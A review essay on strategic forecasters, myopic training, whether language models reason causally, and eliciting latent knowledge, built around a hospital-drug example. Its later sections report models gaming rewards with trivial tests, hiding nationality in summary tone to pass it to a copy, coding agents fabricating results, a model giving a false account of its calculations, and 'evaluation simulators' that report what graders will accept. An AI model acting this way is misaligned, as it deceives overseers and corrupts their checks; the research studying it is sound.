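Economists have mostly studied forecasters who look ahead to fool other people. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) analyzes traders who can bet more than once in a market that pays them for improving its forecast. Suppose two coins each land heads 60% of the time, and two traders bet on whether they will match. Each trader sees one coin, and the first gets another turn after the second. The market opens at a 0.52 probability of a match. The first trader sees heads, so her honest forecast is 0.60, which earns her 0.0064 on average under a Brier score. The second trader can then infer her coin from that forecast and, knowing both coins, takes the remaining profit.

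If she moves the forecast to 0.40 instead, as though she had seen tails, she expects to lose 0.0336. But a second trader who believes her will then move it to 0 or 1, and always to the wrong one. She then corrects it and earns 1. A warier trader would be harder to fool, but Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove for the log score that honest betting isn't an equilibrium when traders' information is independent, as it is with the coins.

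The result reverses when the traders hold separate clues to the same hidden fact, and honest betting is then the only equilibrium. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues give the example of customers who bet on whether a factory used good materials, each knowing only whether her own purchase broke in its first month. For the case where bluffing is profitable, they propose shrinking the profits from later trades, which makes traders care less about the future. The price then converges to what it would be if everyone shared their information.

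A forecaster may also look ahead because it wants to keep its job. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) consider a politician who wants to hire a pollster only if he is good. Good and bad pollsters both learn more as an election approaches, but the good one learns faster. If the politician could see the pollster's information, she would look at how consistent it was, since better information contradicts itself less. But any pollster can report consistent information whatever he has learned, so once he knows that consistency counts, she can't use it to tell whether he is good.

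For outcomes with two possible values, Deb, Pai and Said prove that the best test without random hiring decisions is to ask a pollster for one prediction at a well-chosen time and hire them if it comes true. Suppose each clue a good pollster gets is right 80% of the time, each clue a bad one gets is right 60% of the time, and the election reveals the truth. After one clue, the good pollster is 20 percentage points more likely to predict correctly. The gap grows to 26 points after five clues, but almost disappears after a hundred or so because both pollsters then know the answer. A hospital choosing between agents should therefore test them before the evidence makes the answer obvious, and shouldn't reward an agent for never changing its mind.

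*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) reports evidence that strategic incentives bias the answers professional forecasters give in surveys.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, find a way to keep such forecasters honest over many rounds. Their experts want the principal to follow them as often as possible in future. Before each round, the principal picks an expert at random for every past round and gives that expert a penalty point with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\ell$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss in that past round. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. An expert can lower its chance of a penalty only by lowering its expected loss, so it does best by being honest, whichever future round it cares about.

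*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) had already proved that a similar lottery keeps forward-looking experts honest. Komiyama and colleagues add a proof that the principal ends up doing almost as well per round as if it had always followed the best expert. But they assume that each expert's beliefs are fixed in advance and that the expert treats the rounds as independent. These assumptions exclude an agent that exaggerates to get a trial, because its only gain from the lie is a better belief in the next round.

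### Rewarding one round at a time

Making the agent care only about the current patient removes one incentive to lie but leaves another. The agent no longer has a reason to exaggerate to get a trial, because it loses 0.3176 today by exaggerating and 0.1875 by being honest. But it still lies to steer the hospital away from the drug that works for 30% or 70% of patients, because it gains from that lie on each patient considered alone.

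An agent that counts only the current patient also does less work. Suppose adjusting for severity lowers its reward by 0.02 once and raises it by 0.0144 for each patient. The agent skips the adjustment, but would make it if it counted two patients, because the gain would then be 0.0288. It also assigns no value to a trial, so somebody else has to decide when the hospital should experiment.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of short-sightedness in language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its total reward over a whole task, so it can reinforce an early step for making a later one easier. MONA rewards each step separately. To keep the model useful on long tasks, an overseer adds a reward for steps that seem likely to help later, without waiting to see whether they do.

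In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended only on whether they were valid and correct. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its later code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Short-sighted training with the same rewards led to lower measured reward but better code.

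In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others, but the short-sighted model didn't learn to do this.

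Farquhar and colleagues stress that their method does not address single steps that earn a high reward for the wrong reason. Steering away from the drug is such a step. A model could also mislead the overseer about how useful a step will be. The overseer has to judge the step in advance. When they instead based the overseer's judgment on the outcome after a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the model learned to pass information about nationality to the copy.

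For the hospital, this would mean rewarding the agent for proposing a trial that doctors consider worthwhile, before anyone knows the result. The agent would miss trials whose value doctors couldn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar drawback, since a model trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't understand. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

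### Paying for the trial openly

If the agent chooses treatments itself, the hospital can pay it to experiment. Suppose the agent earns $1 per recovery and is considering the drug that works for everyone or nobody. On average, trying the drug costs the agent 25 cents on the first patient and earns it an extra 12.5 cents on each later one. An agent that counts only the current patient needs a bonus of more than 25 cents to try the drug, while one that expects more than three patients in total would try it without a bonus. With the bonus, the agent can honestly report a 0.50 chance that the drug works and still run the experiment.

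*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, traces the large literature on such bonuses back to Kremer and colleagues. They study people who each choose once and so have no reason to experiment for the benefit of those who come later. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (2023) distinguishes two ways to get such people to experiment. A principal can pay them, or it can use information they lack by recommending the less-tried option to some of them. The second way costs no money, but the principal must withhold some of its evidence from the people it advises.

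*Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) gives a payment scheme in which the expected average payment per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. Paying nothing also worked well on real data, but the scheme did consistently better on some artificial data. *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (2021) points out that agents who learn over many rounds differ fundamentally from the short-sighted agents that most of this research assumes.

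The principal may also have to set bonuses when it can see which options the agent picks but not what the agent gains from them. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) studies this case. It assumes that the agent usually picks the option with the best reward so far, counting the bonus, and that there is a known limit on how often it picks another. Developers who don't know what a trained model has come to prefer would find it hard to justify these assumptions.

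### Which of these effects appear in trained systems

Small networks steered within a single round when Hudson trained them with a reward for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues observed models that were writing tests and summaries set up an easier reward for a later step, and this behavior disappeared under short-sighted training. Neither experiment included a forecaster that could learn from trials its own answers had brought about, so exaggerating to get a trial has so far been shown only in theory.

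The evidence on effort is indirect. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short messages to a wide range of tasks for five older models, including GPT-4o. When the message called the task meaningless or the effort futile, the models wrote less, and another model rated the effort and performance in their answers lower. Promising a $1,000 reward made the models more likely to choose a task, but messages meant to motivate them had mixed effects on how well they did it.

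This resembles an agent that stops working on forecasts nobody will score. But the futility message also described the task as probably too difficult and advised against trying hard, so the models may have just followed that advice. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that frontier models hardly changed their behavior when a prompt restated their existing goal as a performance measure, and suggests that such statements have no effect unless they are built into the actual rewards. A hospital that tells a language model "we will score you on the drug only 5% of the time" may therefore see no change in the model's behavior.

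The effect would have to arise during training. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) varied the setting that controls how much two reasoning models think before they answer. The length of their reasoning hardly changed on arithmetic, and on other tasks the setting mattered far less than the kind of problem. The paper concludes that training largely determines how a model divides its thinking between problems. If developers rarely scored forecasts for unpopular treatments during training, a model could learn to think less about them, and raising the reward or the effort setting afterwards might not undo this habit. In a simple test for the habit, developers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, score one copy's drug forecasts every time and the other's one time in twenty, give both the same number of scored forecasts, and compare how much work each does on a new drug.

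## Do language models work out causal answers or recall them?

Suppose a language model reads the hospital's records and answers that 50% of patients would recover if doctors treated everyone. It may have adjusted for severity, or it may have recognized a textbook puzzle in which a drug looks harmful but works. Either method gives the right answer here, but recognizing the puzzle won't help once the numbers change. If 80% of patients were severe cases, the adjusted recovery rate would be $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, or 32%. A model that still answered 50% would be repeating something it had learned elsewhere.

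### Reciting causal facts

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models can't be causal, though they sometimes appear to be. Many books say that smoking causes cancer, and a model that learns which words go together can repeat this without representing what smoke does to lungs. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model gets a causal question right, its training text already contained the relevant causal facts. In their experiments, the models of 2023 were weak even at reciting such facts.

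A recited fact can still be true, and a doctor who remembers a trial's result is also reciting. But no book describes the hospital's patients. Training on text doesn't rule out learning to reason, though. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained only on an expert's records later ran its own experiments and drew the right conclusions from them. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks, sets of test questions with known answers, to find out whether language models can do something similar.

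### Questions with no facts to recite

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a benchmark called Corr2Cause from letters instead of familiar things. Each question lists which variables are correlated and asks whether a causal claim must follow. A small one, put together from their templates, would be:

> Suppose there is a closed system of 3 variables, A, B and C. A correlates with C. B correlates with C. A is independent of B. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

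A "closed system" has no hidden variables. A and B are independent, so no arrow joins them. The two correlations must therefore come from an arrow between A and C and another between B and C. If these arrows formed a chain through C, or both pointed away from C, A and B would be correlated. So both arrows must point into C, and the claim follows.

Now suppose A and B are correlated, but independent once we know C. Three graphs fit: the two chains through C and the graph in which C causes both. It no longer follows that A causes C. The hospital's records rule out even fewer graphs. Severity, treatment and recovery are all correlated, and knowing any one of them doesn't make the other two independent. Six graphs fit, so no claim about which variable causes which follows from the correlations alone.

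Jin and colleagues tested 17 models and scored them by $F_1$, which combines the share of valid claims a model accepts with the share of its accepted claims that are valid. Accuracy would be misleading because a model that rejected every claim would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4 scored 29%, the best model scored 33%, and random guessing scored 20%.

Further training on Corr2Cause examples raised the best score to 95%. Jin and colleagues then reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, which doesn't change the problem. The best model's score fell to 68%, and another model's fell from 94% to 32%. Rewording the claims lowered the best model's score to 55%. The training had taught the models patterns tied to particular letters and phrases.

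Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, improved the results of five models without further training. They asked each model one small question at a time, following a standard algorithm that starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes links between independent ones, and then works out the directions of the rest. The results held up when the variables were renamed. So at least some of the early failures came from failing to find or follow the right steps, rather than from being unable to do any single step.

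### What a high score on CLadder shows

Zhijing Jin and others released a second benchmark, CLadder, in the same year. Its questions contain short stories with numbers, and cover association, intervention and counterfactuals. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each example combines a causal graph, a query, a program that computes the yes-or-no answer, and a template that turns them into English. Researchers can therefore generate new questions.

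A simple question of this kind would be: "Treatment has a direct effect on recovery. Of untreated patients, 25% recover. Of treated patients, 50% recover. Will treating patients increase the chance of recovery?" The causal graph has one arrow and no confounder, so observing treatment and assigning it give the same probability of recovery, and the answer is yes. But anyone who skips the first sentence and compares the two percentages will also say yes.

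In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that this comparison gives the right answer to nearly all of CLadder's questions about average treatment effects, including some that list seven probabilities. In the hospital example, if a question gave all the recovery rates and began with those for mild patients, 45% without the drug and 80% with it, comparing those two would give the correct "yes" without any adjustment.

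To see how far such shortcuts go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. They gave it superficial features of each question, such as its length, which of the first two numbers is larger, and whether the word "increase" appears. It answered 87% of new questions correctly. The following table compares it with recent language models that had no extra training on the benchmark:

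| | All questions | Average treatment effect | Deterministic counterfactual | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 94.2% | 62.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7% | 99.6% | 88.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 97.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
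| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 93.4% | 69.7% |

Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely scored high because they saw CLadder questions in training and learned the generator's patterns. CLadder has been public since 2023, and many people have copied it. Four smaller models that had probably not seen it scored between 52% and 64%, and further training on 16,000 examples brought all four above 94%. Newer models do better than older ones, but they are both more capable and more likely to have seen the data, so we can't tell from release dates which of these matters.

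The table also contains evidence against this explanation. The answer to a collider bias question depends only on its wording. It is always no if the question asks whether one variable affects another, and always yes if it asks whether one does *not* affect another. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should do best on these questions, as the random forest did, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of them wrong even with reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, where the random forest did no better than chance, GPT-5.5 and Sol were right more than 90% of the time with reasoning. The known patterns don't explain this, though subtler ones may.

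### Taking away what the answer depends on

Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Without the background and the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, the models still did 11 to 21 points better than chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are probably not doing formal causal reasoning, because the correct answer doesn't follow from what is left.

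This conclusion seems too strong where the graph is missing. If a question gives recovery rates by severity and treatment, and the share of patients who are severely ill, a competent reader can guess which graph the writer had in mind. A model that fills in the likeliest graph and then calculates correctly would pass this test too. Guessing could also explain some of the success without numbers, because CLadder's stories often fix the direction of an effect.

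A better test would keep a graph in the question but vary which graph it is. The hospital's table, for example, fits one graph in which the drug helps and another in which it does harm. A model that ignores the graph must give the same answer to both versions, and so get one wrong. Many generated questions don't rule out shortcuts in this way. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) found that, when a program generated questions without restrictions, 57.9% of those about interventions and counterfactuals could be answered with a simpler calculation from a lower rung of Pearl's ladder. To address this, the paper rejected many such questions before using the rest.

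Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer when they shouldn't. GPT-5.2 answered one CLadder question correctly in all 100 attempts, but got it wrong almost every time after Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with other variable names, it was right only 8% of the time. A principal who asked only once couldn't tell that the answer depended on one word.

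### New names and new facts

If accuracy drops when researchers replace familiar variable names, the model was using the names, but it wasn't necessarily reciting. Knowing what "severity" means is a good reason to expect that it affects treatment, and a person would also do worse with the name removed. Invented words may also be harder for a model to keep track of. The reversed alphabet in Corr2Cause is stronger evidence of reciting because the letters never meant anything.

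A steady score doesn't prove that a model reasons, either. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLadder questions that use nonsense words and 95.2% on those whose facts contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary ones. It can't have been reciting facts about the world, since these would often have given the wrong answer. It also did as well on newly generated questions as on the published ones, so it probably hadn't memorized individual answers. But a shortcut such as comparing the first two numbers in a question could also produce a steady score, because it works equally well whatever the variables are called.

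*Think Fast* (2026) includes a test that is harder to pass by using shortcuts. Each question gives all the rules of an invented system. For example, a substance called Dextranol might become active when another, Rexvultane, is toxic, unless a third blocks the effect. The model has to choose one of seven starting variables, and one of three states to set it to, to change a given target as required. A random guess is right once in 21 times. The harder versions require working backwards through longer chains of causes.

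Questions about past cases need a further step. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a hidden number, and returned 12 when the input was 3. To work out what it would have returned for 5, you first have to infer that the hidden number is 4, then calculate 20. If the question reveals the hidden number, only the calculation is left. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compared matched questions that did and did not reveal the hidden value. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, answered almost all the coding questions correctly when the value was revealed, but fewer than half when it was not. They could follow the consequences of a change, but often failed to infer the hidden value from the evidence. Newer models may have closed this gap.

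Results on CounterBench, another counterfactual benchmark, are harder to interpret. Clarke and colleagues found that leading models scored between 49% and 52%, no better than chance, while their random forest scored 79%. They take this as evidence that skill on CLadder doesn't carry over. But *CounterBench* (2025) reports 75.8% for GPT-4o with a prompt that guides it through the causal steps, and 68.0% for Gemini 1.5 Flash without one. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers and got 52.2% from GPT-4o. The format can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3% even when it could reason first. But a much stronger model seems unlikely to have lost an ability that GPT-4o had, so the low scores may be due to something about the prompt or how the models understood the questions.

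### Does more reasoning help?

In the CLadder results, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points. It helped little with average treatment effects, where the models were already above 94% and comparing two numbers is usually enough. It helped most on questions where several steps depend on one another, adding 21 to 27 points on deterministic counterfactuals. These gains are consistent with the models using the extra text to calculate, as the hospital's agent would need to do to adjust for severity. A model should be able to recall a memorized pattern without the extra text, although reasoning might also give it more chances to do so.

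Sol did slightly worse on collider bias with reasoning than without, so more reasoning doesn't always help. These results also compare only one reasoning setting with no reasoning, so they don't show whether accuracy would keep rising, level off or fall as reasoning gets longer. They also don't measure calibration, because a yes-or-no score gives a model the same credit whether it is barely sure or certain. A hospital deciding whether to trust a forecast of "50%" needs to know how often such forecasts come true, which an accuracy of 94.7% doesn't show.

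### When the explanation describes a different calculation

A principal might hope to settle the question by asking the model how it got its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings, traced which parts contributed to an answer, and then suppressed those parts in the real model to check that the answer changed as expected.

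Lindsey and colleagues found that a language model adding 36 and 59 ran two calculations side by side. One produced a rough total, somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

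This model did do a calculation, though not the one it described. In another problem, it needed the cosine of 23,423 as one step, and Lindsey and colleagues found no evidence that it had calculated the number it gave, although their method might have missed a calculation. When the prompt added that someone had already worked the problem out by hand and got 4, the model worked backwards from that answer. Its next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the suggested answer was changed, the cosine it gave changed to match. When the problem needed the square root of 64 instead, the model found 8 whatever answer the prompt suggested.

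A hospital could run the same test by telling its agent that the managers expect a recovery rate of 60%, then asking again with 40%. If the "adjusted" figure changes with the hint, the agent hasn't derived it from the records. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. Their examples therefore show that a model's account of its work can be false, but not how often it is.

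### Agents that report experiments they didn't run

An agent that can run code has more opportunities to claim work it hasn't done. *PRBench* (2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of physics papers. In several tasks, the agent wrote a plausible simulation, but the code crashed or ran too slowly. The agent then filled the output files with rough approximations, values typed into the program, or curves fitted by hand, instead of finding the fault. The files had the right format, so the problem was hard to detect from the files alone.

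Other research has found similar behavior. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) studied three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that they were weakest at planning, running and faithfully reporting experiments. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites the benchmark MLR-Bench, where coding agents produced made-up or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The paper also distinguishes numbers that an agent never produced from real numbers that it attached to the wrong experiment. If the hospital's agent reported 26% as the adjusted recovery rate, a search of its logs would find that number, but only a closer look would show that it came from the raw count.

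But not every study finds this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two research projects and reviewed all their code and the models' raw output. The final papers contained no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a subagent working on part of a project made up or misstated a result, and each time the agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught the mistake.

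These figures can't be combined into a failure rate for current models. The studies used different agents and tasks and counted different things as failures, and two projects is a very small sample. The difference between 80% and none may be due as much to the checking as to the models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which an agent working from a prompt alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the claims could be verified. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the developer built verification into the system.

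### Saving effort or following a habit

These cases differ in how well they fit the idea that agents give a default answer when a calculation would take more effort than the reward justifies. Claude 3.5 Haiku saved no effort by misdescribing its addition, since it had already done the sum. It may have been unable to compute the cosine without writing out the steps, in which case a larger reward would not have helped. The physics agents fit best, since debugging a simulation takes much more work than typing in numbers. But they had already put a good deal of work into the code, and *PRBench* suggests another cause, that agents lose track of their original instructions over a long task.

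Training could also produce the same behavior without the agent weighing the effort of running the code. If developers reward an agent whenever its files have the right format, and nobody reruns the code, invented files get the same reward as real ones. The agent may then keep inventing files even when running the code would be easy.

Researchers could try to separate these explanations by making real data easier to produce, for example by giving the agent a working simulation that takes a second to run. If the agent still invents the data, effort is probably not the reason. If it stops, the result is ambiguous, because training may have taught it to invent data only after code fails. None of these studies varied how much work the task took while holding the reward fixed.

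A principal can protect itself without knowing the cause. The hospital can ask for the program that produced the 50%, run it on the records, and run it again on records in which 80% of patients have severe cases. If the program adjusts for severity, the second run will give 32%.

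## Does training on correct answers give honest answers where nobody can check?

Running the agent's program on altered records shows whether it adjusts for severity, but not whether it should. A trial would settle that, but for many causal questions nobody will run one. No hospital will withhold treatment from severely ill patients to see how many die, and nobody can find out whether a particular patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug. Developers can only train the agent on questions whose answers they know and hope that it answers the others honestly.

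Suppose they train it on records from hospitals that assigned the drug at random. In those hospitals, the share of treated patients who recovered is also the share who would recover if everyone got the drug, so evaluators who just look up that share mark every answer correctly. An agent that reports the drug's effect would get full marks, but so would an agent that reports whatever share the evaluators will look up.

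Suppose both agents are asked about the hospital where doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases. Severity appears only in the doctors' notes, which the agents have read and the evaluators haven't. Both agents believe that 50% of patients would recover if everyone got the drug. The honest agent reports 0.50. The other agent reports 0.26 because it is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluators would mark correct instead of the answer it believes.

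### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the vault and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it while the camera goes on showing a diamond. The predictor couldn't predict the video from a doctored camera unless something in it represented the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts, which people can't see.

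An obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that can use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. This training could produce a direct translator, which finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. The two agree on every training scene where people are right. If people mislabel a scene, training favors the simulator, because it copies the mistake.

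Developers can make the training scenes harder by having someone tamper with the camera. That person knows what happened even if everyone watching is fooled, so their labels would penalize a reporter that imitates the viewers. But a reporter could imitate an extremely careful person who checks for every trick people can think of. It would pass this training too, and would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could help people understand more, but perhaps not fast enough. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it may take far less computation to train a network that predicts how proteins fold than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

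The hospital's developers could try the same thing with simulated patients, whose true recovery rates they know because they wrote the simulation. Training on confounded records would then rule out an agent that reports raw shares, but not one that imitates an expert who adjusts for every confounder experts have thought of.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it may still work most of the time. They find it plausible that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate what the predictor already represents. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

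### When the evaluator can be wrong

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem and prove theorems about it. In their example, an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches her label and 0 when it doesn't. Developers want the agent to then judge code with failures too subtle for her to spot.

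They describe this with a causal graph that includes the code's correctness, the engineer's verdict, the agent's answer and the reward. A variable is latent for the engineer if she can't observe it directly, and the reward can't depend directly on such a variable. She can effectively see whether the code works in the training examples, but not in the harder ones, where her verdict depends on what she infers. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change to the environment.

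The first theorem gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers coincide. The agent's observations must determine the right answer with certainty. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's result that an agent with low enough regret must have an approximately correct causal model. The true model gives the right answer probability 1, so as the agent's regret shrinks, the probability it assigns to that answer approaches 1. Once that probability exceeds one half, the right answer is the agent's best guess, so the agent is honest exactly when it is truthful.

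The theorem covers only some medical questions. It doesn't cover whether a particular patient will recover, because that depends partly on chance and nothing the agent observes can settle it in advance. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, which excludes an agent whose answers determine who gets the drug. But rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the agent may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues point out that if a referee is rewarded each time an infallible video review confirms his call, he does best by making the call he thinks is most likely to be right.

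But the engineer makes mistakes. Suppose she labels 1,000 pieces of code and passes 20 that contain a kind of failure she always misses. An agent that has noticed this habit and can spot the failures earns 1,000 points by predicting her labels and 980 by saying what it believes. Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable, because the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If she mislabels 20 pieces at random, no agent can predict which ones, so none can expect to earn more than an honest agent's 980 points.

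The result follows almost directly from defining a capable agent as one that matches the evaluator as often as possible. But it shows how further training could make an agent less honest. If the developers include one hospital with confounded records, and the evaluators mark 0.26 as correct there, an agent that reports 0.50 can improve its score by becoming less honest. A less capable agent might never notice the pattern, and so remain honest.

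Friedl and colleagues then suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The evaluator then agrees with the true answer to every training question, so an agent that always aims for agreement (an evaluation simulator) does as well in training as one that always aims for truth. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Their impossibility theorem is that a strategy indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training may produce an evaluation simulator, even if all the feedback was correct.

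### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that the developers can't be certain of avoiding a simulator, so "may" here doesn't imply any particular probability. Indifference depends on what the developers know, so a method might produce an honest agent every time and still count as indifferent if they had no way to predict this. Gradient descent probably favors some kinds of agent over others that score equally well, but the developers don't know which kinds.

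The theorem also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. A hospital may record a patient as "severe" while the agent tracks hundreds of small signs, none of which corresponds to that word. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside, so a method that worked in their setting could still fail in a real hospital.

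The theorem covers questions about the value of a variable, such as "Is this code correct?", but not questions about causal structure, such as "Does severity affect who gets the drug?" It partly covers questions about interventions. The agent can learn that the hospital now treats everyone and then answer whether a patient will recover, but the honest answer is a best guess, not a probability. The same problem probably applies to reported probabilities and causal graphs, since evaluators can be wrong about those too, but Friedl and colleagues don't prove this.

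### Does charging for computation favor honesty?

If an honest agent and a simulator earn the same reward, a small extra penalty could decide which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues examine several such penalties, including one on complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while an honest agent needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary may have to grow as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator could be simpler for a large enough predictor.

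Penalizing computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to reason from the video as a person would. But looking things up in an enormous predictor might take longer than imitating a person. The penalty would favor the translator if the training questions were very hard for a person to work out but the predictor had already solved them. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether developers could assemble enough such questions, and leave this to further research.

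In the hospital example, a penalty on computation could easily favor the wrong agent. Suppose again that every training hospital assigned the drug at random. Checking whether severity distorts the records never changes the answer there, so it never improves the score. If each token carries a small penalty, the agent that checks scores slightly lower on every question, and training therefore favors reporting the raw share. The agent might stop checking altogether. In the hospital with confounded records, it would then honestly believe the answer was 0.26, and the hospital would get the same wrong answer as from an agent that was hiding what it knew.

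The penalty instead favors honest reporting if the agent has already calculated the drug's effect for another task, such as predicting how many beds the hospital will need. Reporting that number then takes a few tokens, while working out what a panel of experts would conclude from the records might take thousands. More careful evaluators could therefore help both because they make fewer mistakes and because imitating them takes more tokens.

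Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing a reporter for relying on the last stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that relies on the video is probably imitating a viewer. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera so well that no viewer will notice, and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then compute what viewers will believe before it computes where the diamond is. A reporter can avoid the penalty by using that earlier result to answer "the diamond is safe" whenever viewers will think so.

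Another penalty targets inconsistent answers. If two scenes are almost identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there is probably imitating a viewer. The hospital could ask its agent the same question twice, the second time with a note telling the evaluators that doctors had treated the sickest patients. An honest agent that had already inferred this from the doctors' notes would report about 0.50 both times. A simulator would move from 0.26 to 0.50. An honest agent that hadn't noticed the pattern would do the same, so the test requires separate evidence that the agent had noticed it.

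An agent trained on such comparisons could learn to keep its answers consistent instead of telling the truth. But it would have to anticipate which other questions the developers might compare, and Christiano and colleagues think answering honestly could take less computation. They consider their argument against this method far from conclusive.

### Reading beliefs from inside the network

The impossibility theorem applies to training strategies that depend only on the agent's behavior. If developers could read the agent's beliefs from its network, they could reward it for reporting them. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work.

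Access to the network doesn't by itself guarantee honest answers. The reporter in the vault can already use the predictor's internal calculations, and training still doesn't distinguish a translator from a simulator. The same problem arises when developers train a probe on the evaluators' labels. The probe may find where the network represents the drug's effect, or where it represents what the evaluators will say about the effect, because the two match on the training data.

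Developers could separate them by altering what the probe finds, as researchers did with the Othello network, and seeing what else changes. If they changed the number from 0.50 to 0.26 and the agent became less willing to book rehabilitation places, it must be using that number to make decisions. Changing a representation of the evaluators' opinion should affect only its answers. This test would still not work for an agent that keeps separate estimates for answering and for acting.

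### An AI that explains instead of pleasing

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding the problem by building a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could make its forecasts for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, which would remove the reason to steer events through them.

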